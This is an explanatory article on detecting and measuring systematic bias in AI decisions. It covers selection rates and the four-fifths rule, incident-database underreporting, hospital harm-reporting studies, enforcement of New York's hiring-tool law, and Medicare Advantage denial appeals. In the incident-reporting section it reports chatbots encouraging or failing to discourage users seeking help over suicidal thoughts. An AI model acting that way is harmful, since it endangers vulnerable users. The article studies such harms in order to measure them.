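# Systematic bias in AI decisions that nobody reports, and how to measure it

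## What is systematic bias in AI decisions, and what counts as a flagged decision?

Systematic bias in an AI system is a consistent difference in how the system treats groups of people, visible as a pattern across many decisions. Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use AI to screen applicants, score borrowers, assign care and check benefit claims. When one system handles thousands of cases, even a slight bias against one group affects many people, each of whom sees only their own result. The groups that matter most in law are those that share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

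Researchers usually discuss systematic bias in AI decisions as algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces it to several sources: training data in which some groups hardly appear, labels that reflect old stereotypes, tuning that rewards overall accuracy at a minority's expense, and the conditions in which people later use the product. Any of these can introduce bias without anyone intending it. Birhane's examples include an Amazon recruiting algorithm that penalised women and three commercial facial recognition products whose performance varied with gender and skin tone.

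### Flagged and unflagged decisions

The decision population is every decision or output a system produced in a given period, whether or not anyone objected to it. For a résumé screener, that could be every application it scored from January to March, including the ones it passed. A flagged decision is one that drew a complaint, an appeal, an incident report or an internal alert. All others are unflagged.

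A decision is flagged when a person or monitoring software reacts to it, whether or not the decision was right. A complaint can be baseless, and a wrong rejection can go unflagged. Most unflagged decisions have never been checked.

In an incident review, a reviewer examines flagged decisions after the system is deployed, one at a time or in small batches. The reviewer checks the inputs and asks whether the system followed its rules and reached a defensible result. This works well for errors that a single case file can reveal, such as a wrong date of birth or two people's records merged into one. Systematic bias is harder to catch this way.

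### Two groups of 10,000

Suppose an employer's AI screen receives 20,000 applications, 10,000 from each of two equally qualified groups. The screen passes everyone who scores above a cut-off, with no fixed number of places to fill.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Selected | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| Rejected | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 46% |

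If the screen had passed the second group at the first group's rate, 400 more of its members would have gone through. No one can tell which of the 5,400 rejected applicants those 400 are, because most of the 5,400 would have failed at the higher rate too. A rejected applicant chosen at random has about a 7% chance of being someone who would otherwise have passed. Even this is a simplification, because 400 is a net figure. For example, the screen might have wrongly failed 600 members of the group and wrongly passed 200.

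A rejected applicant who suspects bias wants to know what the screen would have done with the same application from a member of the other group. Birhane describes a standard based on this question, counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would stay the same were the person's race or sex different and all other relevant facts unchanged. You usually can't tell from the applicant's file whether a decision meets this standard, because the file records only what actually happened. There are exceptions, such as when the recorded reason for a rejection is the applicant's sex, but a screen that produces a single numerical score rarely leaves such evidence.

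If a reviewer received fifty complaints from the second group, each file would show a score below the cut-off, the same cut-off for everybody, and nothing out of order. The reviewer could close all fifty cases correctly, by the standards of incident review, without discovering the 46% figure, because the bias is in the distribution of decisions. Computing that figure also requires data on the people who passed the screen, who have little reason to complain, and on the rejected applicants who didn't complain. Groups may also differ in how readily their members report harm, which makes complaints even harder to interpret.

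Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes studies in which students judged a hypothetical company with sex discrimination across all ten departments. Half of the students saw the sex, performance and salary data in one large table. The other half saw the data one department at a time, and were much less likely to spot the discrimination. The students were reading pay tables, not auditing software professionally, but seeing one department at a time is close to what an incident reviewer faces. If anything, the students had an easier task, because each of them eventually saw every department.

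Seeing only some of the totals can also mislead. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they hear about acceptances or rejections, whether or not the decision-maker is discriminating. They suggest that people overlook unstated facts, even ones they could infer. To avoid this error, an auditor needs the numbers of people accepted and rejected in both groups.

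### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. The second group's impact ratio is 46/50, or 0.92.

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted it in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, they would generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially different rate of selection that works against a race, sex or ethnic group. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer who hires 60% of white applicants,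 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios against the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

A ratio of 0.92 passes comfortably. The second group's selection rate could fall to 40%, a loss of 1,000 places, without the ratio dropping below 0.8.

Passing the four-fifths rule does not clear a system, and the agencies never meant it to. The EEOC called it a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcement towards serious discrepancies and gave an example where it fails. Suppose refusing anyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the numbers are large enough to rule out chance and Hispanic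 applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

The gap in the 50% and 46% example clearly meets the statistical part of that test. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a four-point gap is more than five times what chance would typically produce. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the gap is practically significant. It amounts to 400 lost places, but members of the second group are only 1.08 times as likely to be rejected as members of the first, far below the two and a half times in the arrest-record case.

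The rule can also flag practices that are innocent. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is two-thirds, yet hiring one more woman would reverse the picture, and the EEOC would not infer adverse impact from so few selections. An early statistical treatment, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule misses many real cases and flags innocent practices a substantial fraction of the time. The agencies preferred it to significance tests partly because such tests often fail to confirm a large, real difference in a small sample. An AI system that has made 20,000 decisions presents the opposite problem, because a difference can be small but almost certainly real.

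Even so, software developers still treat 0.8 as a pass mark. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticize the field of responsible AI for turning one piece of discrimination law into a general fairness metric and building it into popular toolkits without its legal qualifications.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. Under the 1979 guidance, employers should compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but they don't have to compare, for example, Black women with white women. Suppose four equally large groups of applicants have selection rates of 60% for white men and Black women and 40% for white women and Black men. Men and women are then both selected at a rate of 50%, and so are Black and white applicants. Both comparisons give a ratio of 1, even though white women and Black men have a ratio of 0.67 relative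 to the other two groups.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were correct. To measure that, an auditor needs to know, or estimate, who was qualified. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the system rejects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Auditors compute both rates for each group. If all 20,000 applicants in the example were qualified, every rejection would be a false negative, and the two groups' false negative rates would be 50% and 54%.

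Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. A credit score is calibrated by group if people with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in each group.

These standards can conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. Suppose 80% of one group would repay a loan and 60% of another. If 90% of approved borrowers repay in both groups, and the lender wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers in both, then the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who are approved, must be 36% in the first group and 13% in the second. Unless predictions are perfect, equalising one measure makes another unequal, so anyone who reports bias should always name the measure they used.

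### Disparity and unlawful discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a rate, such as the selection rate or error rate, whether or not it is justified. The example assumes that the groups are equally qualified. In a real audit they may not be, so a disparity may reflect a relevant difference between the applicants. The EEOC wrote that even an impact ratio below 0.8 supports only an initial inference and a request for more information.

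American law recognises two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as a screen would if its designers programmed it to deduct points from women. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group without adequate justification. The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the employer required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements fell harder on Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work.

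A disparate impact claim now has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the old question of whether a device measures what the job requires fits AI screening well.

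The current administration reads the law much more narrowly. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion presumes that selection procedures are job-related and treats disparate impact only as a means of uncovering probable intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40-year-old guidance*, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated disparate impact and intentional discrimination as compatible theories, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

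The Guidelines may not last. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review described a regulatory agenda that projected the EEOC would finish rescinding the Guidelines' interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate impact liability would remain, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

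Both sides of this dispute still find statistics useful. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts them as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. In criticizing the Guidelines, it also observes that an employer often cannot know whether its procedures have an adverse impact until it does a study. The same is true of an employer that uses an AI screen and has received no complaints.

### Allocation decisions and free-form outputs

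Decisions about hiring, credit, benefits and care are allocation decisions, in which the system gives or withholds something, or helps a person do so. An auditor who has the records and knows which group each person belongs to can count how often each group gets the favourable result.

Language models also produce free-form outputs, such as summaries, advice and chat. Before an auditor can measure bias in these, someone has to decide what counts as a defect. For example, a summary of a patient's notes might leave out a symptom, or career advice might steer women towards lower-paid work. Once a person or a model grader (a language model that judges another model's outputs) has marked each output for such defects, the auditor can compare defect rates between groups as before, though bias in the grading can also affect the result.

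Group membership can affect such outputs without appearing in the request. Birhane cites 2024 research in which language models made racist associations about African Americans based on dialect alone, and training on human feedback obscured the problem instead of removing it. A user who receives a slightly worse answer isn't notified, and usually has no other answer to compare it with. The two types of output also overlap in practice. For example, a caseworker may read an AI summary before deciding on a claim, and the claimant may appeal the decision without ever learning that the summary existed.

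## Which harmful decisions get reported, and which do not?

Outsiders usually learn of a flagged decision only if a report of it reaches a regulator, a court, a newspaper or a public database of AI incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into such a database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm happens and someone could notice it.
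- Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the people or software running the database pick up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A case has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so modest differences at each filter multiply into large ones. If 90% of one kind of harm and 30% of another passed each filter, about 53% of the first kind would get in, but less than 0.1% of the second. These rates are invented, and Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate real ones, but they expect the biases to multiply in this way.

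### A crash and a résumé screen

One example of harm is a driverless car hitting and killing a pedestrian. Another is the earlier example of the résumé screen, whose lower selection rate for one group (46% against 50%) meant that group lost 400 places.

Witnesses can report a crash, but nobody sees that a hiring screen has denied 400 places to one group unless the employer totals the results for both groups. Repetition makes this kind of harm harder to detect. A single failure stands out against a machine's usual behaviour, but a screen that marks one group down slightly in every batch has no better behaviour to compare it with.

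The crash is also easy to attribute to the software, since everyone can see that no one was driving. The rejected applicant gets an email from the employer and may not know that software scored the application. The applicant can also think of many other explanations, such as a strong field or a weak covering letter. If a recruiter reviewed the software's ranking first, the decision will seem like the recruiter's own.

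The crash then generates records. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required certain manufacturers and operators to report specified crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Most of these involved property damage rather than injury, so a legal duty to report can get undramatic harms reported too. The résumé screen may leave a complete log of its scores, but that log shows 5,400 ordinary rejections, none of them marked as harmful. This evidence is lost if the employer deletes the scores or replaces the software.

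An employer who does total the results has a reason not to disclose them, because the 46% figure could help someone sue. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. In Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suggested that company lawyers may consider breaking that law less risky than publishing evidence a plaintiff could use.

Whether an incident database records a harmful decision depends largely on press coverage. A fatal crash produces dozens of articles, so the database's contributors can miss most of them and still record the crash. A four-point gap in selection rates might produce one academic paper. Journalists also like to build a story around a person, and the gap has no identifiable victim.

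The scope filter is probably the least important of the six for systematic bias. A database of discrete events suits a crash, which has a date and a place, better than a gap spread over three months of decisions. But some definitions are broader. The OECD's monitor accepts a "circumstance or series of events", which could cover a biased screening system if someone reported it.

Mengesha and colleagues give a moderate chance of inclusion to bias cases that people pursue in court and to incidents that academic surveys uncover. In both cases, somebody has usually already found the pattern. They give the lowest chance to slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces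 the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

### How two incident databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors told the database's staff that they read an article about an incident and then submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find cases in other languages. Human editors check each submission and group articles about the same event.

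The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. It takes clusters of articles from a commercial news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time. Its total is larger partly because it counts some incidents twice. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count an article published a week after the first reports as a second incident. It also includes trend pieces that describe no particular event.

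Both collections draw mainly on news, so they probably miss mostly the same kinds of failure. They over-represent acute, dramatic and novel failures, especially those reported in English, with an obvious link to AI and a victim who can attract attention. A gap in selection rates that no newspaper covered is likely to be missing from both, which limits the benefit of having two databases.

A case study in the same paper suggests that even severe harms can go largely unreported. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, though a few of the 2025 entries summarized a wider problem. In the OECD monitor, they found one individual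 case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates and summaries.

The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to the whole market and count bad responses, most of which presumably didn't lead to an injury. But the gap between a dozen entries and several million conversations is so large that the estimates could be far too high and still suggest underreporting.

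The trend in the entries was also misleading. Entries rose sixfold, but the researchers estimate that the share of such conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%, because chatbot use grew faster than the number of bad responses. A raw count of incidents depends on how often a system does harm, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. An employer therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in complaints alone whether a screening tool is doing harm more or less often.

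### Why rejected people rarely complain

Sociologists of law studied this problem long before it arose in AI. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. People name a harm when they recognise that something has harmed them, blame when they hold someone else responsible, and claim when they ask that person or organisation for a remedy. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat wanted researchers to pay more attention to these early stages, partly because so many grievances end there and leave no court file to study.

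People rejected by an automated screen often can't name the harm, and they may not know that software was involved. New York City requires employers to tell applicants when they use a covered tool, but according to Consumer Reports, researchers found notices from only 12 of 267 employers. The other 255 didn't all necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool. An applicant who did read a notice would still not learn how other applicants had fared.

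How readily people name discrimination also varies over time and between countries. OECD's *Combatting Discrimination in the European Union* shows that survey respondents report more discrimination in countries where more people take part in anti-discrimination activities, such as joining a campaign or publicly defending a victim. It suggests that countries with less of this activity may be underestimating the problem. In Ireland, 17% of adults surveyed in 2019 said they had experienced discrimination in the preceding two years, up from 12% in 2014, and over the same period more people came to understand their rights. The OECD thinks worse treatment explains part of the recent rise across Europe, but it can't say how much.

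Blame is hard to place when an employer buys a screening tool from a vendor and a recruiter approves the result. A claim also takes time and money, may harm the applicant's reputation, and has a small chance of success. Even an applicant who knew about the résumé screen's gap, and the roughly 7% chance of having lost a place to it, might sensibly apply elsewhere rather than bring a claim.

American employment litigation shows how much a claimant's position affects what gets reported. John Donohue and Peter Siegelman's *The Changing Nature of Employment Discrimination Litigation* (1991) compared the discrimination charges that workers filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In 1966, charges over hiring outnumbered charges over firing by about 50%, but by 1985 charges over firing outnumbered those over hiring by more than six to one.

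The scarcity of hiring claims doesn't show that employers had mostly stopped discriminating when they hired. A dismissed worker has lost a salary, knows how the employer treated colleagues, and may have years of good appraisals to cite, while a rejected applicant usually doesn't know who got the job. The ratio isn't a clean measure of how visible each kind of discrimination is, because other things also changed over those two decades, including the number of women and Black workers in jobs they could be fired from. The figures are also forty years old, but AI screening is used mostly in hiring, where claims were already scarce.

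Even people who are sure they have suffered discrimination seldom report it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) cites reporting rates of between 5% and 11% from surveys by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The agency surveyed people of African descent, Muslims, Jewish people, LGBTIQ people, and Roma and Travellers. The main reason people gave for not reporting was that nothing would happen or change. Between 30% (in a 2021 survey of Roma) and 49% (in a survey of LGBTIQ people) gave this reason. The Commission had earlier pointed to other obstacles, including fear of reprisals, low compensation, and the difficulty of gathering evidence.

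These surveys count only people who believe they have experienced discrimination, so they measure what happens after naming. If all 400 people who lost a place to the résumé screen knew it and reported it at these rates, the employer or regulator would receive 20 to 44 reports. But none of them can know. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment is better placed, because they at least receive a refusal and can appeal it.

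### Hospital inspectors who checked the records themselves

Measuring the share of harm that goes unreported requires looking for harm without relying on reports. The best measurements come from American hospitals. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has twice checked for unreported harm, using separate samples of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

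The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of possible harm, then doctors reviewed 420 cases in detail and identified 302 harm events. Of these, 128 were adverse events, which include longer hospital stays, permanent harm and death, and 174 were temporary harms that needed treatment. The inspectors then described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it.

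The second study covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* had found that a quarter of them were harmed, and in 2025 the agency's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* examined how the hospitals had responded to that harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures.

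| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events the doctors found | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals replied | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| What counted as capture | An incident report | An incident report or any other surveillance system |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
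| Changes that followed | 5 | 11 |

The fall from 86% to 49% overstates the improvement in reporting. In the later study, a hospital also got credit if it found the harm by a method other than reporting, and hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records. If hospitals had also missed every unclear event, the 49% would be 65%. Other errors understate the improvement. The inspectors asked about events that were two years old in the first study and about five years old in the second, and HHS OIG acknowledged that poor record-keeping or worries about liability might have led hospitals to under-report what they had captured.

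Most missed events looked routine to the staff. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff in the 2025 study did not consider 46% of missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Staff said they couldn't tell 20% of missed events apart from the patient's underlying illness. Another 16% were of a kind the hospital didn't normally record, though Fierce Healthcare puts this at 18%. Staff agreed that the system should have caught 8%, and 4% came to light only after the patient had gone home.

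Hospital administrators gave similar explanations in 2012. They thought 62% of all the events went unreported because staff hadn't seen them as reportable, for example when there was no obvious error, the harm was an expected side effect, or it happened so often. Another 25% were of types that staff commonly reported but hadn't this time. None of the hospitals whose administrators the inspectors interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report.

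In the 2012 study, staff reported every patient fall but only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The 16 unreported events included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The later study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Whether an event was sudden and familiar as an "incident" seems to have mattered more than how serious it was. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it. Catheter infections are common and develop over days, and staff reported only one of 17 catheter-related events.

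Of the 34 administrators whom the inspectors interviewed, 22 said under-reporting made their measurements of harm inaccurate. They worried that it drew resources towards events like falls and away from slower ones like blood clots. Ten said their data were hard to interpret, since a rise in reports could mean more harm or better reporting. Yet the organisations that accredit hospitals told HHS OIG they wouldn't examine how a hospital collected its reports unless they saw evidence of a problem.

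Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside authorities. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later study, federal or state rules required them to report 15 externally. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Those mandatory reports therefore covered five of the 266 events.

The reasons harm to patients goes unreported largely apply to AI too. Staff overlooked harm that resembled a normal result of treatment, and a biased rejection can be overlooked in the same way because rejections are a normal result of screening. A disparity also doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, just as a harm event doesn't prove a mistake. But while a doctor can often recognise harm from one patient's record, a reviewer usually can't recognise systematic bias from one applicant's file. A random sample of files would help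 an auditor only if it were large enough to compare the groups.

Nurses also have advantages in reporting harm that rejected applicants lack. They see their patients every day, have medical training, and work for institutions that must track harm as a condition of receiving Medicare money. So complaints probably capture an even smaller share of the harm from biased AI decisions than hospitals captured of the harm to their patients. We can't tell how much smaller from the hospital figures, so neither 49% nor 86% is a valid estimate for AI.

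### Complaints about hiring software in New York

New York City has tried to enforce Local Law 144, its law on AI hiring tools, mainly through complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for the law, had enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective".

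The auditors tested the complaint line by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The hotline did not log most of the test calls as complaints about automated hiring tools, so a later search of the records would have missed them. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

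Applicants who called that line would have been an unusual group. They would have known that an employer used AI, suspected a violation, and found out which authority was responsible, even though the auditors considered the instructions on the city's website unclear. Most would then have failed for a reason unrelated to the merits of their complaint.

The department also did its own review of the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The potential violations are procedural and don't show that any of the tools was biased. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so it would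 have missed any company that ignored the law entirely.

According to DLA Piper, the department neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had broken the law. Its officials replied that they saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led them to rely mainly on complaints. Relying on complaints is reasonable, since a small agency can't inspect every employer. But the lack of evidence is a weak argument. If most calls never reach the department and its reviewers overlook most of the possible violations in front of them, it would have little evidence of non-compliance even if the problem were common.

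The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will write clearer instructions for complainants, train staff to route complaints, and track each one from intake to enforcement. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up ways to find violations that nobody has complained about.

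## What can reported cases reveal about all the others?

The New York officials judged employers in general by the few complaints they received. That inference depends on how likely a wronged applicant is to complain, and the complaints don't contain that information.

### Harm rates and reporting rates

Ignoring false reports, the number of reports from a group is its size multiplied by two rates:

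reports = group size × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the share of a group that the system harms, and the reporting rate is the share of those harmed who report it. An investigator who knows the group's size and how many of its members reported harm can calculate the product of the two rates, but not either rate alone.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide claims from two groups of 50,000 people.

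| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm rate (wrongful denials) | 4% | 8% |
| People wrongly denied | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 2% |
| Reports | 200 | 80 |

The software wrongly denied the second group twice as often as the first, but an investigator who saw only the last row would think it treated the first group two and a half times as badly as the second. The ranking reverses because the groups differ more in reporting (fivefold) than in harm (twofold).

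The agency would also receive 80 reports if the software had wronged 1.6% of the second group and a tenth of those people had reported it, or if it had wronged 0.16% and all of them had. Waiting another year wouldn't separate these cases. At the same rates, the totals would reach 400 and 160, which would give a more precise estimate of the error rate multiplied by the reporting rate, but no more information about either rate. Checking the reports wouldn't help either, since all 280 are genuine.

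False reports add a second term to the formula, which is the number of people the software treated correctly multiplied by the share of them who complain anyway. If that share were 0.2% in both groups, the totals would rise to 296 and 172. A reviewer can often remove false reports by examining the files. Missing reports are harder to deal with because, without a complaint, the reviewer doesn't know which files to examine.

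Genuine reports set a minimum for the number of wrongful denials. The agency knows that it wrongly denied at least 200 people in the first group (0.4%) and at least 80 in the second (0.16%).

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance provides real figures for the same problem. Nearly all members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, need their insurer's approval (known as prior authorisation) before getting certain kinds of care. Insurers must tell the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) how many requests they denied, how many denials were appealed, and how the appeals ended.

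*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

These figures put limits on the share of denials that insurers would overturn if patients appealed all of them. Insurers have already overturned about 9% of denials (11.5% multiplied by 80.7%). Nobody appealed 88.5% of denials, so we don't know how many of those insurers would have overturned. The total share would be 9% if all of those appeals failed and about 98% (9% plus 88.5%) if they all succeeded, which is between about 380,000 and 4 million denials.

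These are worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the unappealed denials. The width of the range equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher success rate among the appeals can't narrow it.

The bounds are just as loose for individual insurers. At Kaiser, patients appealed 1.6% of denials and 51% of those appeals succeeded, which gives a range from 1% to 99%. CVS had the highest appeal rate of the large insurers KFF compared, at 19.9%, so every insurer in that group has a lower bound below 20% and an upper bound above 80%. Appeals alone therefore can't show that one insurer's denials are worse than another's.

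More detailed figures exist for the expensive care that can follow a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined 19 insurers' June 2024 decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) also gives OIG's figures for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The last two columns show the same calculation for each kind of care.

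| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Insurers' denials of nursing care may well be much more doubtful than their denials of long-term hospital care, as the successful appeals suggest, but the bounds don't rule out the opposite.

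Narrowing the range requires an assumption about which denials people appeal. If the denials that nobody appealed would have been no easier to overturn than the appealed ones, the success rate of actual appeals is the upper limit, and the range for all services shrinks to between 9% and 81%. That assumption is reasonable if doctors appeal the strongest cases, but less so if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal. HHS OIG's inspectors took the 95% success rate as a reason to worry about the nursing facility denials that nobody had appealed.

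HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reviewed a random sample of 250 denials from June 2019 and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the usual success rate of appeals. The year and the standard differ from those in the 2024 data, but the result is a reason not to treat appealed denials as typical.

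These percentages don't measure AI's error rate. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't separate the decisions it influenced from the others. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents needed to justify the care. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid the next stage, where an independent reviewer hears the case and a loss can lower the plan's public quality rating.

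### A lawsuit over reversal rates

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and patients' estates allege that the insurer used the program nH Predict, in place of doctors, to decide how much care people needed after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they argue that the company knew the program was inaccurate because over 90% of claim denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies using the program.

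*UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, by the law firm AGG, quotes the complaint, which alleges a "90% error rate" and also that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of denials went to appeal and 90% of those appeals succeeded, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%, even if every reversal corrected a mistake.

A high reversal rate doesn't show that one company's methods are unusually bad either. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, also a defendant, processed half of the nursing facility requests in HHS OIG's review. Insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials, but the figure for all insurers and contractors together was 95%, so the others' denials were probably overturned almost as often.

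In February 2025, the court let two contract claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (March 2026) reported that the company had to hand over documents about the algorithm. Those documents could show much more than the reversal rate can, including whether anyone used the algorithm to deny claims.

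### Why the 2025 figures are not comparable

The data on Medicare Advantage insurers changed in several ways between 2024 and 2025, which makes it hard to tell whether insurers became stricter or overturned denials on appeal less often. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that they denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, compared with 7.7% of all requests in 2024. They overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 80.7% in 2024.

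| | 2024 figures | 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Standard and urgent together | Standard only |
| Insurers | All that report to CMS | The largest, with 69% of members |
| Averages weighted by | Number of requests | Number of members |
| Appeals | To the insurer | All levels, including external review |
| Numbers of requests and appeals | Published | Not required |

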